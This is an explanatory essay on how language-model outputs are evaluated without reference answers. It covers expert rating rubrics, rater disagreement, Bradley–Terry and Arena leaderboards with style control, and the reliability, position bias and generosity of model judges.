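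Each item in their dataset has a position, a critique of it and at least one expert's ratings of the critique, from 0 to 1. The rubric has seven parts:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on what the critique attacks
- strength, or how well the attack succeeds
- correctness
- clarity
- dead weight, or how much of the text is irrelevant
- single issue, or how far the critique keeps to one point
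- an overall rating

Three raters could agree on the quality of two critiques of an argument without settling whether moral conclusions ever follow from facts. The argument was meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what she believes, and the raters gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another was that the premise that all her beliefs are true contains the hidden moral claim, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. The language model Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9.

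Splitting a judgement into parts can also create disagreement. Four raters scored a critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. The rater who gave the highest strength score gave one of the lowest centrality scores. Readers can interpret the critique as either a strong attack on a minor point or a weaker attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore score models by multiplying strength by centrality, instead of using either score alone.

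The benchmark based on this dataset is called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other benchmarks into a single index. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, LMCA contains 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. Error in the experts' ratings limits even a perfect model's score, and Epoch AI reports an estimated ceiling of about 0.85, based on around 50 critiques that four to six people rated independently.

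It is tempting to compare the 0.85 with the 53% from TASTE and credit the difference to the more detailed rubric. The two numbers are on different scales, though they can be roughly converted. If two sets of scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of r, then

probability that they rank a random pair the same way = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to ranking about 82% of pairs the same way. But a ceiling is the agreement between perfect scores and imperfect ratings, and most LMCA critiques have only one rating. If a perfect model's scores would correlate at 0.85 with one expert's ratings, then the ratings of two experts with independent errors would correlate at about 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, and would rank 76% of pairs the same way. Converting correlations to percentages in this way is crude, because LMCA ratings are far from normally distributed, but 76% is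 still well above 53%.

The tasks differ in too many other ways for this gap to measure the rubric's effect. The critiques range from worthless to decisive. The TASTE proposals all came from one model and went through the same selection, and 72% of their scores were 2 or 3, so raters had smaller differences to detect. Raters can also find a flaw in an argument by reading it, whereas a proposal's value depends partly on how experiments would turn out. Four of the six LMCA raters helped write the dataset paper, so they presumably understood the rubric better than newly recruited researchers would. Writing style may also have helped them agree. Cooper and colleagues warn that long critiques written by the team are almost always strong, that model-written ones are disproportionately weak, and that raters can often tell the two apart.

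To measure a rubric's effect, an evaluator has to hold the items fixed and vary the rubric, as Baig and colleagues did with models. Adding the scoring guide to the prompt raised Fable 5's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, but Kimi K3's only from 58% to 59%. A guide can therefore help some models predict raters' judgements. Testing whether it also helps raters agree with each other would require the same experiment on people.

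### Does discussion remove errors or create conformity?

People who talk and then agree may have corrected each other's mistakes, or one may have given in. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 classify the causes of 129 disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Researchers can often fix such problems in conversation by pointing to a sentence or a paper. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. An experiment might eventually show which expectation was right, but it is hard to see what would show that one set of weights is wrong.

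In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple proposal to check whether successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards leave detectable traces. The researcher's partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. They agreed to differ and kept their rankings, but the first researcher eventually gave both proposals a 3, perhaps because the partner was persuasive or to be polite.

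Baig and colleagues' design rules out the simplest kind of conformity, in which a researcher gives in to a partner. That would increase agreement within the pair, but not necessarily with the other pair, who took no part in the conversation. A subtler kind remains possible because all ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre. If discussion favours whatever view is easiest to defend in that community, both pairs will move in the same direction, whether or not the view is right. The instruction to form preferences that an experienced researcher would share also encourages this. One could test whether the shared view is right by carrying out a sample of the proposals and seeing which ones produced useful results.

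Cooper and colleagues offer better evidence that raters correct real errors. Four people rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings about their differences, under instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's final average, using a weighted average of the differences on the rubric's parts. These distances ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the meetings and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards, a drop that either error correction or conformity would produce.

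But Emery Cooper, the main rater, had also rechecked most of these ratings before seeing anyone else's. Rechecking alone reduced their distance from the group's eventual average from 0.123 to 0.077. Much of the original distance therefore probably came from slips and hasty readings, since Cooper can't have been conforming to ratings she hadn't seen. This evidence is imperfect because Cooper could consult model judges' ratings while rechecking, although these seemed to help little, and because the final average includes Cooper's own ratings and those of colleagues she may have persuaded.

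If so, evaluators could get some of the benefit of discussion with less effort by asking raters to look again on their own before they talk. They should also keep the first ratings, as the LMCA team does. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* points out that users can then track how much discussion changed each rating.

### When several ratings are defensible

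Three large disagreements remained after the LMCA meetings. In one, raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. In another, they disagreed about how compelling a thought experiment was, and in the third, about how far a position had already allowed for the objection. More discussion might not have helped, because a rubric does not always specify what a rating should take into account.

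Cooper and colleagues describe such a case, in which two raters score a critique differently although both have understood it and followed the rubric. The critique targets the position that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. It relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this view intuitive, so one rater could call the critique fairly strong. But philosophers have raised serious objections to the view, and a rater who takes them into account will give a lower score.

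In their 2025 NeurIPS paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Luke Guerdan and colleagues use "rating indeterminacy" to describe cases where a rater could reasonably consider more than one rating correct. Most evaluations still make each rater choose one. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set instead, meaning every rating they consider defensible.

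In the invented deference evaluation, suppose that 100 people rate a reply in which Model A apologises but repeats its original advice. Twenty accept only a 1, because the advice did not change. Twenty accept only a 4, because the model apologised. The other 60 consider both ratings defensible. If those 60 have to choose one rating and 40 of them pick 1, then 1 gets 60 votes and 4 gets 40. If only 20 of them pick 1, the result is reversed. The majority label changes although nobody has changed their mind about which ratings are defensible. Response sets would show in both cases that 80 people accept a 1 and 80 accept a 4.

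Forced choices can therefore make raters seem to disagree more than they do. They also affect which model an evaluator chooses as a judge. Across 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

TASTE let its raters mark two proposals as roughly equal, but its labels still record one preference per pair. On 16 of the 92 proposal pairs, most of the available scores from researchers in the other discussion pair favoured the proposal that the label marks as worse. A model that agrees with those researchers loses the point. Models report a probability for each preference, but the benchmark turns it into a single choice, so a model gets no credit for indicating that a pair is contested.

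An evaluator could keep the whole distribution of ratings instead of only their average. Suppose four researchers give one proposal scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both average 3, so the average alone can't distinguish them. But a funder looking for a few outstanding projects might prefer the divisive proposal, while a supervisor who needs a safe project for a student would prefer the one everyone rated 3.

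Decisions need one number. A funder with money for one project has to rank the proposals, and a developer comparing two models needs to know which did better. But evaluators can keep the individual ratings until the decision is made, which matters because those ratings can't be recovered from an average. Whoever decides can then average them, count the 5s or look at the lowest score, and has to state which rule they chose.

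A more serious difficulty is that estimating a distribution takes many raters. If two of four researchers favour a proposal, the share among all such researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Raw distributions also include misreadings, which should not count as legitimate points of view. For a small panel, it seems best to have raters recheck their work and discuss factual mistakes, and then to report any remaining disagreement along with the average.

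## Ranking models by pairwise comparison

Raters who can't explain what separates a 3 from a 4 can often still say which of two replies is better. Comparisons also remove differences in severity between raters. If a strict rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient rater scores the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, both would pick the same winner in every pair. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) adds that researchers often treat the steps of a rating scale as equal in size, an assumption that comparisons avoid.

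Asking raters which of two replies is better leaves "better" undefined. In the hypothetical deference evaluation, a rater asked which reply defers more might pick Model A's for its tone or Model B's because it abandoned its advice, and the vote doesn't record the reason. It also doesn't record how large the difference was or whether either reply was good.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Evaluators usually turn comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model a single strength, β, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

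P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Equivalently, the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. If A wins 60% of the time, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and the difference is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The Elo scale used in chess takes logarithms to base 10 and multiplies by 400, so the same difference is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70 points. Leaderboards often also add 1000 to every score. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls such rescaling cosmetic because it doesn't change the predictions.

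Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 1500 means nothing by itself. The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two score differences add up to 0.81, and A should beat C 69% of the time.

The best-known ranking of this kind is Arena, a public website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Users type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1505 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 1500. Mistral Small, an early-2025 model that costs less than a five-hundredth as much as Fable 5, scored 1274. If these scores follow the chess convention, Fable 5 should win 50.9% of votes against Muse Spark 1.2, and Mistral Small should still win about 21% of votes against Fable 5 despite trailing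 by 232 points.

### Ties and cycles

The basic model does not account for ties, so the result depends on how evaluators handle them. Suppose A wins 50 of 100 comparisons, B wins 30, and 20 are ties. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 62.5% and a lead of 89 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives 60% and 70 points. Ocampo and colleagues count each tie as two comparisons, one won by each side, which gives A 70 wins out of 120 and a lead of 58 points. Other versions of the model estimate the chance of a tie separately.

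According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has counted votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats toward its rankings since May 2026. It leaves out comparisons where the user skips the vote. Some of those users presumably saw no difference between the responses, so the data omit some ties.

Preferences can also form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. This can happen even if every rater is consistent. One rater might value accuracy and rank the models A, B, C. Another might value brevity and rank them B, C, A, and a third might value warmth and rank them C, A, B. Each model then wins two votes out of three against the next one in the cycle. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, when the actual rate is two-thirds. When raters apply different standards, a cycle is a sign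 that the question was too vague, but a single list of scores doesn't show the cycle.

Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on two crowdsourced datasets. Researchers fitted each system to part of the data and compared its ranking with the win rates in the rest. They also checked whether a model that beat a second model ranked above every model the second one beat. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, especially when some models had far more comparisons than others. Bradley–Terry could also be accurate, but only when models had similar numbers of comparisons.

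If a single strength score for each model were enough to explain the votes, comparing some pairs more often than others would make some scores less precise but wouldn't favour any model. When the results contain cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a model can rank higher by facing mostly the opponents it does well against. Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to comparisons between models that appear often. This stops the ranking from depending on how often each pair is compared, but it widens the confidence intervals.

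### How many votes a ranking needs

For a comparison between two models, the 95% margin of error in Elo points is roughly

margin = 340 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of votes and p the win rate. With 100 votes and a 60% win rate, the margin is about 70 points, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to 140. With 1,000 votes, it is about 22 points. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed.

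In October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* gave a version of Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 1484 ± 7 from 9,408 votes. The formula also gives a margin of 7 points for that many votes between evenly matched models. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 460,000 votes, so the one-point gap between the top two scores in September 2026 is almost no evidence of which model users prefer.

Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above the model's own, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of the model's own. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind the leaderboard, includes a top-ten list based on 140,000 votes. OpenAI's o3 was fourth on that list with 1079 points, but by this rule it could have been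 anywhere from second to at least ninth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, because no other interval in the top ten reached its own.

### Precise scores for the wrong thing

These intervals describe how much scores would vary with another sample of similar votes. They don't cover the possibility that voters reward something the leaderboard's readers don't care about, or that the ranked model isn't the one people can use.

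Both problems arose with Llama 4 in April 2025. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that its experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version and changed its policies. More votes for the experimental version would only have given a more precise score to a model tuned to win votes.

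*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates how developers can get higher scores by testing models privately and reporting only some of the results. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, whose scores each have a margin of error of ±7 points, and publishes the best score. By luck alone, that score will be five or six points too high on average, about the gap between the first and third models above. The paper also finds that developers of proprietary models had more access to Arena data than open-source developers, which made it easier for them to fit their models to the leaderboard.

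Arena still lets developers test several variants, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but a variant that developers chose because voters like its style keeps its advantage, since the new voters will like that style too.

### Style control

Arena's answer to the problem of manner is to estimate the effect of style and subtract it. The method comes from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They fit the Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression, which predicts each vote from the two models involved, and add terms for style. With length as the only style term,

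log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ × z

z = (length of A's reply − length of B's reply) / (sum of the two lengths)

The coefficient γ measures how much a longer reply helps, whichever model wrote it. Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths makes it relative. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) gives z = 0.02 when the replies have 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 when they have 20 and 40.

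For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, A's replies typically have 600 tokens and B's have 400, and γ is 1. Then z is 0.2, and length contributes 0.2 of the 0.41 difference in log-odds. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to a 55% win rate, so the adjustment reduces A's lead from 70 points to about 36.

The regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of the model only if relative length varies. If A's replies were always 50% longer than B's, votes between A and B could not show whether users liked A or liked longer replies. The estimate relies on comparisons where A's reply is shorter, and on votes between other models. It also assumes that length helps every model equally.

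Li and colleagues adjusted the ranking for reply length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later added terms for the number of emojis in a reply and how positive it sounds. A competing leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for length, formatting and how long the reply takes to load.

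Arena uses the same technique for biases unrelated to writing. When it began inserting comparisons into ordinary chats, it found that users favoured the reply on the left, an order effect that model judges also show. Users also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Since May 2026, the regressions for text, vision, search and documents have included a term for each bias.

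The effect of style on votes depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard, and made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model the default there again while it studied the difference.

### When better answers are also longer

Style control may remove real quality from a model's rating. Li and colleagues give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a reply longer and may also make it better. The regression attributes to length any improvement that tends to accompany it, so the rating excludes that improvement.

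In the 60% example, A's longer replies might include a warning that B leaves out. If users vote for A because of the warning, cutting A's lead to 36 points is a mistake. But the cut is justified if users skim both replies and choose the one that looks more thorough. The votes and lengths could be identical in both cases, so collecting more of them wouldn't show why users preferred A.

Unlike the raw score, the adjusted score estimates which model would win if the replies had the same style, although the models may never write such replies. Someone choosing a chatbot for its actual replies may want the raw ranking, while someone looking for the better reasoner may prefer the adjusted one. Publishing both shows how much the adjustment changes the ranking.

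Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials. An experimenter could change the length of a reply but keep its content, then see whether the votes change. This would be far better evidence than a regression, though it is hard to shorten a good argument without losing part of it.

Style control can also remove too little. The effect of any feature that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone, still counts towards the model's estimated strength. Measuring a feature isn't always enough either. In the deference example, Model A apologises every time and Model B never does, so adding a term for apologies to the comparisons between them would not separate the effect of apologising from the models' other differences.

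### A hundred debates against experienced debaters

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, had raters score presentation and substance separately. They entered Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters who did not know the debaters' identities picked a winner and scored each side from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions.

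The model won 51.2% of the time, presumably 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, since majority verdicts on 100 debates would give a whole percentage. If the 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 47% to 56%. But raters of the same debate heard the same arguments, and if they always agreed, the interval would be about 41% to 61%. The model could be slightly better or slightly worse than its opponents, but the result rules out a large gap.

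The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most dimensions of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the case was. It still did not win comfortably, perhaps because the raters gave presentation little weight when they picked a winner, or because its advantage was small. The model did better on average score, ranking 6th of the 21 debaters. Its presentation would have helped there if the average counts presentation as much as substance.

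The separate scores are useful because the win rate alone would suggest that the model and the humans debated equally well in every respect. But the same raters picked the winners and gave the scores, and a rater who has decided that a side won may score its evidence more generously. Raters' own views also tended to move toward the side they had picked, whether it was the model or the human. The winners may have been persuasive, or the raters may have wanted their opinions to match their verdicts.

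### Arguments ranked by models

Ocampo and colleagues replaced the human raters with models to see whether they would produce the same ranking. They used 1,271 short arguments on 20 debate topics. Crowdworkers had already compared these arguments in 13,952 pairs, choosing the stronger argument or a tie on logic, rhetoric and how far it helped to resolve the disagreement. Twelve open models, all older than the current ones, then each judged the same pairs three times. Ocampo and colleagues took the majority label and fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking.

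The best results came from Llama 3.3 70B with three examples of human judgements in its prompt. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.477 with the human ranking and a Kendall correlation of 0.327, which means that the two rankings put about 66% of pairs of arguments in the same order. On individual comparisons, the model gave the same label as the crowdworker 52.9% of the time. A rater who didn't read the arguments would have matched 35.8% of the time by choosing labels at random and 46.9% by always choosing the first argument, which is six points below the model.

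Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.493 and call it moderate, but the conventional cut-offs don't apply because this can't be ordinary kappa. Their random labels score 0.286, where ordinary kappa would be close to zero. With 52.9% agreement, an ordinary kappa of 0.493 would also require chance agreement of only 7%, and it must have been higher because crowdworkers used each of the three labels more than 7% of the time.

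Olmo2-7B, a smaller model, gave the same labels in all three runs, but its ranking had essentially no correlation with the human ranking. It chose the second argument too often, but because people preferred the second argument in about 40% of pairs, it still matched them slightly more often than random labels did. The settings left some randomness in the models' choices, yet several models, including Olmo2-7B, repeated their labels for all 13,952 pairs, so the runs may not have been independent.

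It is unclear how much better a model could have done, because only one crowdworker judged each pair on each dimension and there is no measure of how much crowdworkers agree. Each argument appeared in about 22 comparisons, which makes the human ranking more reliable than a single vote, but human error must still explain some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

The rankings from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but each had a correlation of only about 0.47 with the human ranking. Noise in the human votes would produce this pattern even if both models judged arguments well. The pattern would also appear if both models favoured some feature that people don't value, such as confident phrasing, which Ocampo and colleagues mention as a possible influence on judgements of logic.

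## What changes when a language model is the judge

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 language models in five weeks. No panel of experts could judge so much so quickly, which is why so many evaluations without a reference answer now use a model judge. Like human raters, model judges can misread texts and apply different standards, and they also make some errors that human raters don't.

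### One judgement, step by step

In the invented deference evaluation, a program would build a prompt from the one-line question, the conversation and an instruction to end with a score from 1 to 5. The judge model would then write its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, and the software would draw one at random according to those probabilities. Judges often write some reasoning before the score, so a different early word can lead to a different argument and score. A second program would find the score in the text and store it.

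This last step fails if the judge doesn't use the expected format. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) excluded one small model as a judge for this reason. The pipeline studied in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) records such failures as "no preference", so a judge that gave no usable verdict looks like one that found two replies equally good.

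When a prompt leaves out a criterion, the judge's scores can vary randomly between runs. Suppose the prompt doesn't explain whether an apology counts as deference, and the judge gives one of Model A's apologetic replies a 4 in 60% of runs and a 1 in the other 40%. Two runs would then match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Many evaluators set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. The judge might then return a 4 every time, and evaluators couldn't tell from the repeated scores that the question was ambiguous.

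If the judge compares two replies instead, one of them has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict.

### Judges that disagree with themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on 61.3% of the pairs. A judge that gave its usual verdict 85% of the time on every pair would have about the same rate, though real judges are probably very consistent on some pairs and close to random on others. On SummaC, where the judge only decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, alpha was higher, ranging from 0.33 to 0.79.

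Qwen 3's accuracy on SummaC hardly changed between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Some of its verdicts did change (its alpha was 0.79), but the changes roughly cancelled out in the average.

Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also warn that switching off sampling lowers accuracy, but the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, within the ordinary variation between runs. A better reason to keep sampling is that repeated runs show which verdicts are uncertain.

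More recent judges seem to give more consistent verdicts when they judge the same item again. Norman and colleagues measured the repeatability of 16 judges at temperature 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose labels reflect objective correctness. Verdicts therefore still varied somewhat, even at temperature 0. The team turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so these judges might behave differently in normal use.

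### Repeatable verdicts that depend on the order

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing the judges each pair of replies in both orders. Differences in quality then cancel out, so a judge with no position bias should pick the first reply half the time. The bias is the distance between 0.5 and the rate at which it actually does so. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of the 16 judges, 0.992, but a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

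A judge that always chose the first reply would be perfectly repeatable, so high repeatability and strong bias are compatible, though the paper calls the combination a paradox. None of the other 14 judges had both such high repeatability and such a strong bias, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004.

Order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its average position bias is low, because it may favour the first reply in some pairs and the second in others. MiniMax-M2.7 had a position bias of just 0.020 on MT-Bench. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that reversing the order changed 14.7% of the model's verdicts on another benchmark. Evaluators should report how many verdicts changed as well as the average bias. Krumdick and colleagues count a pair as a tie if the two orders produce different winners.

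### Why 85% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.5

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap, which was 34 to 41 points for every judge, to chance agreement.

Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. The paper describes the three labels (first reply, second reply, tie) as balanced, which makes chance agreement one third. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77, but its kappa was 0.51. Ties probably explain the rest, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all pairs. If kappa does include ties, about half of the gap comes from adding them (85 to 67) and half from correcting for chance (67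 to 51). On RewardBench, which has two labels and no ties, the average gap was only 10 points.

A headline figure of 85% may leave out the pairs on which people saw no clear difference. Those pairs matter when an evaluator compares two models of similar quality.

Doing well on one benchmark is also weak evidence that a judge will do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench, which records preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench. Part of this drop is noise, since the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were close together. But on JudgeBench its kappa was 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.88, a gap that barely appeared on MT-Bench. Neither benchmark tests how well a judge rates deference.

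### What a missing reference answer does

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, had models judge answers in three languages with and without a reference answer in the prompt. Without one, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. In the most extreme case, adding it reversed 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts. A reversed verdict isn't necessarily a better one, but the changes generally agreed with human labels on the subset of answers that had them.

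Krumdick and colleagues' explanation is that a judge without a reference must be able to answer the question itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions and graded several models' answers to them. The team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Judges then saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to pick the correct one. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa.

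| Reference in the prompt | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

With a human reference, GPT-4o judged well even on questions it could not answer. Using its own wrong answers as references made its judgements worse. Evaluators who have a model write the references therefore need to check them. GPT-4 wrote the 40 references that MT-Bench supplies for maths and reasoning, and 15 of them were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

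Newer and much stronger judges than GPT-4o have the same problem. In the solar-cell study, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Claude Opus 5.5 had a kappa of 0.982 when it had the answer key and 0.557 when it didn't. Without the key, it accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the correct ones.

Opus 5.5's errors nearly cancelled out in the average. It reported that 23% of the answers were correct, and about a fifth were. This was partly luck, because a judge with the same error rates would give a score of only 58% to a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the wrong answers and reported that 62% of all answers were correct.

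Judges can be too generous even on open questions, where there is no fact to look up, as Claude Opus 4 was with the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on single replies without references and found that the scores bunched near the top of the scale. The paper suggests that most replies look strong in isolation. Such tightly bunched scores can't separate a good reply from an excellent one.

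Writing a reference for an open question may not help. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many acceptable answers. The evidence that references can help is good. In one test, a judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) was 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with neither a reference nor background knowledge, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference. The evidence of harm is weaker. A reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences in summaries as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

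Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend first testing a judge on a sample that has reference answers. For philosophical arguments, an evaluator could include some with known mistakes and check whether the judge detects them.

### What missing definitions do

Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used language models to place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10, such as one from weak to strong commitment to liberal democracy. Gemini and Grok scored the parties first when given only the meaning of each scale's two ends, and later when given written definitions. On the 187 placements that both models scored both times, the average gap between the two models' scores fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and their correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. In a larger repeat with eight models and 204 placements, the average gap fell from 2.43 to 2.12.

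In one case, a model that had not been given a definition of the liberal democracy scale scored the Israeli party Likud +4 because it takes part in elections. The score fell to −3 when the model was given the definition, which also covers how a party uses power. Both scores are reasonable answers to different questions, and the definition determined which question the model answered.

Gara argues that an arbitrary instruction would have moved the scores without bringing the models closer together. This seems wrong, because any instruction that both models follow can bring them together. If the prompt told them to score parties by the length of their names, they would agree almost perfectly. More generally, suppose each model moves a fraction w of the way from its own score towards a score that the prompt suggests. Then

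new gap = (1 − w) × old gap

whether the suggested score is right or wrong. The fall from 2.81 to 2.50 needs a w of only 0.11. Gara does concede that the result can't separate movement towards the correct score from movement towards an anchor in the prompt.

Experiments with reference answers make it plausible that judges agree more because they follow what they are given. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that adding references raised the average agreement between 11 open judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. But judges also tend to follow bad references. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges deliberately wrong references, the judges' agreement with experts on one set of questions fell from a kappa of 0.46 to 0.21. A panel that follows the same wrong reference could therefore agree more while being right less often.

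An evaluator could test for this by adding a third condition with a clear but wrong definition. If agreement rises as much as it does with the correct definition, the rise is not evidence of better measurement. The evaluator could also compare the scores with outside evidence, such as how the parties voted in parliament. A definition that improves measurement should bring the scores closer to that evidence.

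Gara's own ratings are the only human ones available for comparison so far, but he had one model rescore 117 placements using documents such as party platforms. Its new scores differed from its old ones by 3.7 points on average, while each model's average distance from the others was only 1.9 to 2.3 points. The test was small and used one model, and parties may describe themselves flatteringly, so the new scores aren't necessarily better. But the result suggests that the models agree partly because they learned similar things about these parties in training.

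Definitions can also leave terms ambiguous. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham overthrew the Syrian government and now governs the country. When nine models scored its stance towards the regime, five gave −9 or −10 and four gave between +7 and +8, depending on whether they interpreted "the regime" as the old government or the new one. The median is −9, but it would be about +7 if one of the five had used the other interpretation.

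### Verdicts that the rubric does not explain

A judge given a detailed rubric may not base its verdict on it. Feuer and colleagues had four judges compare replies to 500 difficult user queries. The judges scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The team used a regression to predict the overall verdict from the five scores. The share of variance left unexplained ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off, and averaged about 55%. Allowing for curved relationships and interactions between criteria made little difference.

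The paper's title calls this variance noise, but some of it may have other sources. A judge could be responding to a real quality that the rubric leaves out. Judges were also instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the topic, so a regression with fixed weights would fit poorly even if they followed the instructions. Repeating the judgements would help separate random noise from these other sources, because the noise would not recur.

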